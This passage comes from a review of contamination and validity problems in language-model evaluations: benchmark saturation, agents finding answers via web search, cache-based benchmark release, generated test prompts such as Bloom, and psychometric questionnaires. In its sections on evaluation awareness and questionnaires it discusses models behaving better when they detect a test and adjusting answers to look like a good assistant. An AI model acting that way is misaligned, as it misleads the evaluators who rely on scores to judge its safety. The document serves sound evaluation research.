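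By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on the choice of √n. When n replaced √n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed little.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The comparison included 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, so reclassifying one private benchmark would change that group's share of saturated tests by 25 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with secrecy having no effect or a fairly large one.

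Saturation also differs from contamination, because models can reach top scores on a secret test by learning to do the task. Keeping a test private can therefore prevent leaks from inflating scores without delaying saturation. Akhtar and colleagues did not measure how much leaks had inflated the scores. They suggest that developers gradually adapt to a fixed format even without seeing the items, which would be distribution-level exposure. That is plausible, but the proportion of saturated benchmarks rose only from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and the age trend was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend larger tests and regular changes to the hidden items.

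### Tests with web access

A cutoff date doesn't prevent contamination if the model can look up the test while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on six medical benchmarks. The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web and reads pages before it answers.

The agent came across pages with explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many websites have copied. It answered about 95% of those questions correctly, compared with 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaked answers added roughly 2.5 points to the total score.

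The study's headline figure of up to 4% is less convincing. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those for which its searches returned no pages related to benchmarks. It found explicit answers to only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may reflect which questions led the agent to such pages. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions for which its searches returned no such pages than on the full set.

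Frequent leaks can have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its accuracy was 97% without web search and 99% with it. Valyu, an agent that appears to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on those 100 questions but had a leak rate of 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

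Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same isolated collection of documents, publishing full search logs and restricting access to test items. An isolated collection makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't test how well an agent handles the open web. With search logs, evaluators can keep the task realistic and separately rescore the questions affected by contamination.

### Publishing a model's internal state instead of the text

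Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to make a benchmark public without publishing its questions as text. A language model would read each question, and the benchmark's designers would release the model's resulting internal state. Other researchers could load this state and let the model answer from there.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes two vectors for the token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from it. The model stores these vectors in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, the designers would publish:

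(K and V for tokens 1 to t in layers 1 to L, h_t^(L−1), Y)

Here h_t^(L−1) is the state of the last token just before the final layer, and Y is the correct answer as ordinary text. The model can produce the first token of its answer from the cache and this state alone. It then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache and continues as usual.

Ordinary pretraining needs the text itself, because the tokens are both the input and the correct predictions. For the baker problem, a web crawler would find a large file of numbers and the answer "25", but not the question.

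Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that this also prevents fine-tuning on the answers, because the model would have to process the question first. This claim seems too strong, because the cache already contains the result of that processing. A developer could load the cache, calculate −log P(Y | cache) for the published answer and adjust the weights that process the answer. The cache would become less accurate as the weights changed, but a few training steps might be enough. The format should prevent accidental training much better than deliberate cheating.

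The proposal sets three requirements:

- **Irreversibility:** recovering the original text must be infeasible or too expensive to be worthwhile.
- **Equivalence:** the model's output from the stored state must be close to its output from the text.
- **Interoperability:** it must be possible to convert the state for another model without losing the other two properties.

Irreversibility and equivalence conflict, because a model that can use the stored state just as it would use the text may also be able to repeat the question when asked. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss attacks that reconstruct text from a cache, though these attacks work less well on many newer architectures. They suggest adding noise, disguising the cache or keeping the encoding model's weights secret. None of these measures clearly stops a model from quoting what it has just read without also making the state less useful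 for answering.

Interoperability is the largest unsolved problem, because one model can't use another's internal states without translation. The designers would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would calculate a mapping from the anchor's internal space to the target model's. A longer-term alternative describes each state by its similarity to a few hundred shared examples, which gives all models a common set of coordinates. The supporting evidence comes mainly from related tasks, such as connecting the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. The proposal is a position paper that leaves testing these methods on benchmarks to future work.

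Poor translation would also distort the scores, because a model similar to the anchor would receive a more accurate version of each question and might score higher for that reason alone. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest running existing benchmarks in both forms to measure this error for each model.

The files would be large but manageable. In Llama-2 7B, 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, so a question as short as the baker problem takes about 12 megabytes. Heavy compression could reduce the 50 gigabytes to around 350 megabytes, and Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate about 3.7 gigabytes for the whole of MMLU. The format suits tests in which the question is complete before the model begins to answer, but not conversations or agent tasks, where each new input depends on the model's last response or action.

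## Free-form test prompts written by a language model

Given a short description, a language model can write conversations that test for traits such as sycophancy. Puzzle generators and news databases do not supply such conversations. These free-form prompts cost little, suit almost any subject and can be new on every run, but they may still include semantic duplicates. The choice of writer model can also change the test result.

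### Spreading questions over a subject

A model asked to write 40 questions about drug interactions may well repeat the same few kinds. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a pipeline that first divides up the subject. From a one-line description, the writer model lists the attributes in which the questions should differ. For drug interactions, it listed four levels of severity, two mechanisms and four patient contexts, which gives 32 combinations. A second prompt produces surface features, such as phrasing, that can vary without affecting the answer. A third produces a rubric, and a fourth produces one question and reference answer for a given combination.

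If S is the set of combinations and N the number of questions, each combination receives at least

⌊N / |S|⌋

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 40 questions and 32 combinations, each combination gets at least one, and the pipeline uses the other eight to balance the individual attributes. The guarantee disappears when there are more combinations than questions. Adding three age groups would make 96 combinations, and the minimum would be zero.

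The formula also doesn't measure whether a question fits its combination of attributes. When asked for a question about a moderate drug interaction in pregnancy, the writer model described a pregnant woman taking lamotrigine for bipolar disorder together with oral contraceptives. These drugs do interact, but a pregnant woman has little reason to take contraceptives. None of the four prompts includes a check that would catch this. The list of attributes can also have gaps. For example, the patient contexts don't include children, so the sampler never selects them.

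Apartsin and Aperstein generated 120 questions on drug interactions, clinical reasoning and law. Most of the questions were useful for ranking models, since on 71% of them the scores of three models differed by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Writing the solution before the question

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) put much more work into checking. Their pipeline, FLAME, writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters an expert has selected. It first removes the end-of-chapter exercises so that the writer model does not copy them. Gemini 3.1 Pro designs the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 verifies them.

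The designer first summarises the chapter as a graph of concepts and the links between them. It then builds a solution as a second graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each edge is an operation from the chapter. Finally, it writes a question that this solution answers. For the baker problem, it would start with 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 59 = 25, then invent the trays and rolls. The verifier can check the solution's steps one by one, which is easier than solving a finished question from scratch.

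Each draft then goes through seven steps:

1. The designer adds anything a reader would need who does not have the chapter.
2. The verifier checks the solution, the correct answer, the wrong options and the connection to the chapter, and the designer repairs any faults.
3. The designer cuts unnecessary words.
4. The designer removes phrases such as "according to the chapter".
5. The pipeline checks the question for clarity and contradictions.
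6. The verifier accepts or rejects the question.
7. The designer repairs a rejected question and sends it back to step 1, until it passes or runs out of attempts.

To avoid repetition, the designer sees all the questions already accepted for the chapter, and an embedding filter later removes any that are too similar.

FLAME produced 1,854 questions for $515, or about 28 cents each, compared with more than $260 per question for GPQA. The $515 almost certainly does not include the 118 hours that two experts spent inspecting samples. The experts found 3 wrong answers among 100 randomly chosen machine-learning questions, none among 80 on corporate finance and none among 22 on personal finance. Islam and colleagues compare these results favourably with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The corporate finance result supports the comparison, but the other two provide weaker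 evidence. Finding no errors in a sample of 22 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

The experts also examined 88 questions on which Gemini's or Claude's answer didn't match the answer key, because a strong model's apparent mistake can reveal a wrong key. They found two wrong keys. This is normally a good way to look for errors, but here the same two models had written and verified the questions. If both shared a misconception, their answers would match the wrong key and the question would be left out of the sample.

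### From a configuration file to a conversation

Sycophancy and similar traits may only show after several turns, so researchers need conversations to test for them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that generates conversations about a behaviour the researcher specifies. The tool's "seed" is a configuration file rather than a random number.

One of their tests measures delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. The configuration file contains this definition and two real examples of sycophantic replies about health. It limits conversations to five turns, disables the target model's reasoning and assigns Claude Opus 4.1 to every stage of the pipeline.

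In the understanding stage, the model reads the file and writes a description of how the behaviour appears, why it matters and what happens in the examples. The later stages receive this text as background, partly to stop the model from refusing to write about a harmful behaviour.

The ideation stage produces scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt for the target model and an example of how the behaviour might appear. Gupta and colleagues mention a user who believes in telepathic communication with a pet. A scenario built on this idea might feature Marta, who lives alone and thinks her dog sends her thoughts. The target would play a wellbeing assistant, and a sycophantic target might offer her tips for receiving the messages more clearly.

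In the rollout stage, a model writes the system prompt and plays the user. Marta might first say that the dog has told her his heart tablets are poison. If the target replies that dogs cannot send thoughts, she might object that the dog warned her about last week's storm. If the target asks what else he has said, she might say that she is throwing the tablets away. The conversation ends after five turns, or sooner if the behaviour clearly appears.

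A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share that score at least 7. On this test, Anthropic reported a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bloom can also test agents, with the rollout model making up the output of every tool, so the target may treat files that do not exist as real. This is cheap and safe, but Gupta and colleagues point out that it cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences.

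### Whether a model can have seen a new prompt

Apartsin and Aperstein argue that a benchmark generated anew on each run "cannot have been seen during any student's pretraining" (the student is the target model). This is nearly always true if "seen" means seen word for word. The only exception would be if the writer model reproduced a question from its own training data, which is unlikely when it has to write a long question for a particular combination of attributes. Apartsin and Aperstein compared 400 generated items with 491 from five public benchmarks and found no shared run of 13 words.

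The argument does not extend to semantic duplicates. Writer and target models learn from much of the same web text, and a writer model asked for a basic question about negligence will tend to produce a typical one. In CoEval's example, a jogger trips over an exposed tree root in a city park, breaks her wrist and claims that the city is liable. Teaching materials on negligence contain many similar accidents. A target model that learned to answer a question about a loose paving stone could answer this one too, even if the two texts share no phrases.

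In the tests by Spiesberger and colleagues, 13-word filters missed nearly all semantic duplicates. We would therefore expect CoEval to find zero overlap whether or not its generated items had semantic duplicates in the training data. The 491 comparison items are also a tiny fraction of a model's training data, and Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that their search does not cover any model's full pretraining data.

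Working from textbooks does not solve the problem. FLAME's questions are new, but target models may have trained on the same books, and a worked example in one of them can use the same steps as a generated question. Islam and colleagues also showed the designer a few problems from established benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, which could lead it to write questions in a format that developers already train on.

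The overlap is greatest when a model answers its own questions, as in CoEval, where models take turns as writer, target and judge. The two models used to create FLAME were also among the 12 it tested. Answering its own questions could give a model an advantage even without contamination, because the kinds of problem it tends to write may also be easier for it to solve.

Settling this would require a target model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could generate a few hundred questions and search that data for semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for existing benchmarks. They could then run the same search on new questions written by human experts to see whether writer models produce more duplicates than people do. A high rate would not prove that scores are inflated. Testing that would require training one copy of a model with the duplicates and one without,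 then comparing their scores on the generated questions. Apartsin and Aperstein ran neither the duplicate search nor the training comparison.

Semantic duplicates are harder to define for Bloom because its conversations have no correct answer. A training dialogue in which a user claims to hear a cat's thoughts and receives a careful reply would certainly prepare a model for Marta. If the model is equally careful with delusions it has never encountered, it has learned the behaviour the test is meant to measure, but if it is careful only about telepathic pets, its score overstates how well it has learned that behaviour. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by comparing the model's scores on scenarios that resemble the training dialogues with its scores on scenarios that do not.

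### Why 50 variants are not 50 independent tests

Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 prompts contains ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each. One version of Marta's story might change her name, and another might replace the dog with a parrot.

If a model humours Marta about the dog, it will probably humour her about the parrot as well, so the second conversation adds little information. Suppose there are k scenarios in m versions each, counting the original, and the behaviour appears in a share p of conversations. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two versions of the same scenario. The variance of the measured rate is then

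p(1 − p) / (km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for km independent prompts. The second is how much similarity between versions increases that variance. Dividing km by the second factor gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error at a rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.9 points |
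| 0.5 | 16.7 | 12.0 points |
| 1 | 10 | 15.5 points |

Gupta and colleagues do not report ρ. They found that versions of a scenario received similar scores when their average was very high or very low, and more varied scores when it was in the middle. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since five scores on a scale that ends at 10 can average 9.5 only if they are all close to 10. Estimating ρ would require comparing the variation within scenarios with the variation between them.

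Near-copies within a test also make it more vulnerable to leaks. If the training data contains a semantic duplicate of one scenario, it can affect five of the 50 conversations, but it would affect only one if all 50 scenarios were distinct.

Variants are still useful for finding out what triggers a behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Behaviors*, part of the documentation for a newer implementation of Bloom, gives a configuration with five scenarios in three versions each, making 15 tests. One version changes a trivial detail and another adds emotional pressure. Comparing each changed version with its original isolates the effect of that change, but the overall rate is based on only five situations.

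### Testing Bloom on models with known quirks

Nobody knows how sycophantic a production model is, so Bloom's rates can't be checked against a true value. Gupta and colleagues therefore created ten altered models by giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a system prompt that described a quirk, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart, and did this three times. The rollout and judge models did not have access to the quirk prompts.

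Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the ten quirks. The rate of defending objects, for instance, was almost zero in the unaltered model and around 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This is good evidence that the generated conversations can bring out the specified behaviour. The test was fairly easy, though, because the configuration files gave the writer model exactly the same description of the quirk that the system prompts gave the target. Two production models that differ slightly in how much they flatter users would be harder to tell apart. The experiment also involved no leaked material, so it shows that Bloom is sensitive to differences in behaviour but doesn't show whether it resists contamination.

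Bloom also ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour their own work when judging. The ranking matched that of an earlier test in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had supplied examples modelled on that test, so the match mainly shows that Bloom can reproduce an existing method.

### How the writer model changes the result

The choice of writer model can affect which weaknesses a test can find. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 prompts for a test of political bias. Grok 4 wrote far more prompts with a strong Democratic slant than the others did, Kimi K2 wrote more with a strong conservative slant, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote policy questions. A target model that shows bias only in reply to loaded questions could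 look impartial if GPT-5 wrote the test.

Other settings also shifted the prompts. Adding two politically charged examples to the configuration, one from each side, made the prompts more charged in both directions. Giving the writer model web access and pointing it to the two main US parties' websites made the prompts mostly neutral questions about policy. The effect of the writer model's reasoning is unclear. The Bloom report describes it as unimportant in the main text, but reports in the appendix that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

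The model that plays the user matters as well, even when the scenarios stay the same. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios for three quirks and four models carried out the conversations. One quirk was increasing pep, where the target becomes more cheerful as the conversation goes on. With GPT-5 playing the user, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the unaltered one on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points with the other three. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model hardly had the quirk. However, the researchers' impression was that GPT-5 simulated technical environments best, so it is not simply a poor choice.

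Changes like these would matter less if they affected all target models equally. To check whether they did, Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under different settings and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. The average rank correlation between pairs of r rankings is (rW − 1)/(r − 1).

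| Setting varied | Number of rankings | Kendall's W | p-value | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Length of conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 4 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The evaluator here is the model that runs Bloom's stages. When its reasoning effort changed, the rankings agreed only weakly, and unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about a fifth of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three models changed. Anthropic's summary that rankings stay "largely consistent" is therefore fair for the least biased model but overstates the consistency of the rest. The experiment covered only four models and one behaviour, so it cannot establish how unstable such rankings are in general.

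A writer model can also be too weak for the job. In *MACEval*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had language models act as interviewers that ask harder and harder questions until the target model fails. On a task about tree-shaped data structures, the answer keys written by Qwen2.5-7B differed from a program's 56% of the time. Results were similar whichever model asked the questions on most tasks, except debugging. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the interviewer, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached difficulty level 17 and Llama 3.1 8B reached level 12. With Qwen2.5-7B, they reached levels 13 and 11. The weaker interviewer ranked the two models in the same order but reduced the gap between them from five levels to two.

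### New prompts for each model or one frozen set

By default, Bloom generates new scenarios every time it runs. In their comparison of 16 models, Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The rates mostly varied little between the three sets, which suggests that 100 conversations are enough to detect large differences between models. Small differences are harder to interpret because each model faced different scenarios, and one may have had easier ones.

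Using the same scenarios for every model removes this source of error. Let τ² be the variance in scores between scenarios and σ² the variance between repeated conversations about the same scenario. If a hard scenario is equally hard for two models, the difference between their average scores over n scenarios has these variances:

Different scenarios: 2(τ² + σ²) / n

Same scenarios: 2σ² / n

For example, if τ is 2.5 points, σ is 1.5 and n is 100, the standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.21 points. A test with different scenarios would need almost four times as many conversations to be equally precise.

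Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the newer implementation, saves the scenarios and scoring criteria as text files, which researchers can read, edit and reuse with any number of target models. The documentation advises removing unrealistic scenarios before the test. This is sensible as long as nobody has seen the results, because a developer could otherwise drop the scenarios in which its own model did badly.

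Conversations can still differ when the scenarios are fixed, because Marta's second message depends on the target's first reply, and another model playing Marta would write it differently. Bloom also offers a static mode, in which every target receives the same system prompt and the same single user message. This gives the cleanest comparison but misses behaviour that develops over several turns.

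A frozen set of scenarios is unseen only the first time it is used, because testing exposes the scenarios to the companies that run the models. The best compromise is to generate a set after all the target models have finished training, use it unchanged for one comparison, and replace it for the next.

Gupta and colleagues recommend always citing Bloom's results together with the configuration file. The file lets others repeat the method, but it does not reproduce the same prompts the way a random seed in a program would. Repeating the method also requires the same writer model, which its developer may have withdrawn. And because the configuration files for Bloom's published tests are public, a developer could use them to generate thousands of similar conversations for training. New scenarios from the same file would not exactly duplicate the training data, but there would still be distribution-level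 exposure because the model had trained on conversations like them.

### Models that recognise a generated test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. In Bloom's four published tests, the judge model looked for signs of this evaluation awareness, such as a remark in the target's reasoning that the conversation was probably a test. Only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed such signs. The others may have detected the tests without mentioning it. There was less opportunity for signs to appear in the delusional sycophancy test, where the models' reasoning was switched off.

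One response is to exclude conversations in which the model shows that it suspects a test. In a test of self-preferential bias with 150 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself less often when it showed awareness of being tested or when the scenario seemed unrealistic or invalid. Removing the conversations with high scores for any of these problems slightly raised the measured bias. This is consistent with awareness improving behaviour, but a clumsy scenario could also both arouse suspicion and fail to bring out the bias. Filtering also makes models harder to compare, because each model loses different conversations, and models that don't voice their suspicions lose none.

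Petri Bloom also has an optional filter that checks, at an earlier stage, whether the simulated user's messages are realistic. Removing conversations afterwards cannot help with models that recognise a test without saying so, but more realistic messages would.

Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could get worse if Bloom's output becomes part of future training data. This danger differs from that of a leaked mathematics problem because a model trained on published Bloom transcripts could learn to recognize the typical features of a generated test, such as a lonely user who reveals a dangerous plan by the third message. The model might then be more careful with simulated users than with real people in the same situation, and its score would make it look safer than it is.

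New scenarios do not remove this risk if the same writer model produces them in the same style. Changing the writer model or basing scenarios on real conversations would make the style less familiar. But the choice of writer substantially affected the results for political bias and increasing pep, so evaluators would have to run older models on the new prompts before comparing new scores with earlier ones.

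## Measuring personality and values: known questionnaires and traits derived from models

A personality questionnaire has no correct answers for a model to memorise, but a model can still learn the items, what they measure, and how each answer affects the score. For example, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a standard test of five broad traits, has respondents rate how strongly they agree that "is reserved" describes them, and agreeing lowers their extraversion score. A model that has learned this could present whatever personality its training has associated with a good assistant.

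Contamination here can therefore shift the measured profile in either direction from the one that unfamiliar items would produce, so no score looks suspicious by itself. The three kinds of exposure still apply. A copy of the inventory on a psychology website is an exact duplicate. An item from another test, such as "I say little in company", works as a semantic duplicate. Distribution-level exposure comes from the many other questionnaires that pair short self-descriptions with a five-point scale. Textbooks and research papers also explain what each item is meant to measure, which few sources do for an arithmetic problem.

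### What 21 models knew about four questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on the 44-item BFI and three other inventories. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) covers ten values such as security and power, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers moral concerns, and the Short Dark Triad covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. This table gives averages over all the models and inventories. The guessing rates for the last two tasks are for a five-point scale.

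| Task | Average result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number | Similarity of 0.31 | 0.32 for a plain description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's key word | 39% correct | No uncontaminated model available |
| Match an item to its trait | F1 of 0.94 out of 1 | 0.2 for guessing on the BFI |
| State the score for each answer option | Error of 0.44 points | 1.60 for guessing |
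| Choose the answer that gives a requested score | Error of 0.45 points | 1.73 for guessing |

The first result does not show that the average model remembers the items. Han and colleagues measured the embedding similarity between each reconstruction and the real item, and a dictionary-style definition of the trait was just as similar to the item. GPT-5 is a clear exception. Its reconstructions reached a similarity of 0.56, and it filled in 79% of the key words.

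Scores for recovering key words are hard to interpret because models can guess some words they haven't memorised. Models recovered 57% of key words on the PVQ-40 but only 34% on the BFI, perhaps because the PVQ-40's fuller sentences about a person's goals give more context. As a rough baseline, Han and colleagues use the 10th-percentile score across models, which is 41% on the PVQ-40 and 16% on the BFI. Newly written items in the same style would give a better baseline, since no model could have memorised them.

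A model that correctly matches questionnaire items to traits may understand the traits without remembering the test. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can assign "is talkative" to it.

The requested-score task has the same weakness, because the prompt names the trait and tells the model to reverse the scale where necessary. Several recent models, including GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and most of the Qwen3 models, came within about 0.1 to 0.2 points of the requested score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 0.47 and 0.56. Han and colleagues interpret success as a sign that models have memorised the scoring rules and can apply them, but some models' results don't fit this. The largest Qwen3 model was off by 1.06 points when stating the scores of the options but by only 0.12 when aiming for a score. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with errors of 0.10 and 0.77. Success on the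 requested-score task may depend more on how carefully a model follows the instructions than on what it has memorised.

The study therefore shows that many models could adjust their profile if asked. An ordinary questionnaire score would be misleading if they also did so without being asked, which the study does not show.

Memory of a questionnaire's exact wording may matter less than the term "contamination" suggests. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of real employees. No model could recite more than 4.7% of the items, and recall was unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled those of people. But the survey was translated from well-known international instruments, so a model could know what an item measures without having seen its Lithuanian wording. The result is therefore stronger evidence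 about exact duplicates than about semantic ones.

### Recognising the trait from the wording

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked for signs that recognition affects the answers. They rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking long after others have run out of things to say.

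If models answer consistently because they recognise the trait, the rewrite should make their answers less consistent. On the BFI, the traits explained 49% of the variation in item scores before the rewrite and 24% after it, with 9% expected by chance. On the PVQ-40, the share fell from 53% to 43%, with 23% expected by chance, and only five of the eight models showed a drop.

These results are suggestive, though the new items may also be worse measures of the traits. A moderately talkative respondent might agree that they are talkative but deny that they outlast everyone else in a conversation, which is a much stronger claim. The models could also still recognise many of the traits after the rewrite. Their F1 score for identifying which trait an item measured fell only from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40.

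Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, helps to separate the two explanations. In four pairs of models, tuning raised the share of variation explained by the values from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40, while the share stayed at 45% on the rewritten items. Poorly written items alone would not explain why tuning raised this share only where the value was easy to recognise. However, four pairs are too few for even a perfectly consistent difference to reach the usual level of statistical significance, and Song and colleagues found no such pattern on the BFI.

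### When models agree with everything

A profile can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to leaks. Personality tests usually include forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

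x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is a bias towards one end of the scale and ε is noise. k is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. If R_f and R_r are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, the estimates are:

Trait = m + (R_f − R_r)/2

Bias = (R_f + R_r)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item. Its estimated trait is 3, the midpoint of the scale, and its bias is 1. The model would score 4 for neuroticism on a test with only forward-keyed items, but it would look calm on a test with only reverse-keyed items, because each 4 would be scored as a 2.

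A trait moves the averages R_f and R_r in opposite directions, while a bias moves them together, so their covariance across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Among 20,993 people who took a 300-item Big Five test, the correlations between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, compared with +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 language models. By this measure, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people.

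The usual reliability checks do not reveal the problem. Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different items correlate, was 0.85 to 0.96 for models on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, a range normally considered good. On balanced tests, alpha fell to around zero or below. Across 29 personality and risk-taking instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items.

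Behavioural tasks have the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B will seem to prefer risk. Designers can avoid this by putting the risky option in each position equally often.

The word "largely" in the title fits small open models better than leading commercial ones. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five of those gave the same answer to every item. Bias was measured as the gap between the two keyings, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its average size was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The trait estimates clustered around the middle of the scale. If post-training had given every model the same strong personality, bias would also dominate the differences between models, but the estimates would lie away from the middle.

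Balanced items do not protect against contamination, though. A model that recognises a neuroticism test and presents itself as calm will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues likewise note that their method counts social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good, as a trait. They also found less bias on personality items than on risk instruments, and suggest that this is because training data contain more about personality tests. If so, a model's familiarity with a test can make the test look like a better measure.

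### Rating free-form answers for values

Another approach removes the rating scale and infers values from what a model writes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, introduced a method called GPV, which works in four steps:

1. The target model answers open questions, such as requests for advice about a dilemma.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each answer into short statements that each reveal a value. One of the paper's examples is a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
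3. A small rater model, ValueLlama, estimates how likely each statement is to be relevant to a given value, and how likely it is to support or oppose it. If the statement is relevant and takes a side, its score is P(support) − P(oppose).
4. The pipeline averages these scores for each value.

If the rater gives the statement about equal rights a 90% probability of supporting universalism and a 2% probability of opposing it, the statement scores 0.88 for that value.

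GPV needs no published items, and the researchers had a language model write new questions. As with other free-form test prompts, new wording rules out exact duplicates far more reliably than questions with the same meaning. Advice columns, for example, have often covered the choice between a job one loves and a job that pays well. The method also changes what the score means, because a model that recommends a secure job to an anxious user may be responding to the user's values rather than expressing any of its own.

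Ye, Xie and colleagues tested 17 models and found that GPV matched psychological theory better than questionnaires did. For four pairs of values that should go together, the average correlation was 0.57 with GPV and 0.21 with self-reports. The evidence from people is much weaker. On 791 blogs, GPV's scores for four broad values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with scores for the same values from an established dictionary of value words. The researchers count these correlations as support because they have the expected sign, but two measures of the same thing should agree far more closely.

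In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings instead of a rater model's to link text to values. They took 104 real queries from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five responses to each. Then 681 people rated how similar responses were to their own thoughts and filled in short questionnaires about their values and personality. If people who value security tend to identify with a response, the response counts as an expression of security, even if it appears to be about something else.

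This produced labels quite different from those a reader would assign. When the researchers first asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed particular values, only 11.25% aligned with the intended value. However, the links between responses and values or traits are noisy. About 46 people rated each response, and the team kept the 836 of 7,800 possible links with a correlation stronger than 0.3. With about 46 raters, roughly 330 unrelated pairings would pass this threshold by chance, so up to two-fifths of the kept links could be spurious.

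Song and colleagues used the dataset to compare models' questionnaire answers with the responses they are likely to write. They calculated the probability that each model would produce each response and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits. Two questionnaires for the same set of values or traits produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The correlations between the questionnaire rankings and the probability rankings averaged only 0.11 to 0.31. The models were also poor at identifying which value or trait a response expressed, with an F1 of 0.09, so they had little opportunity to adjust to it.

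The noisy links may explain part of this gap. Values explained about half the variation in questionnaire answers, while the response probabilities showed no grouping by value. Even people's own ratings of the responses grouped only weakly, with values explaining 8% of the variation, compared with 2% expected by chance. That 8% is a fairer standard for the models, but they still fell short of it.

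### Building a value system from model text

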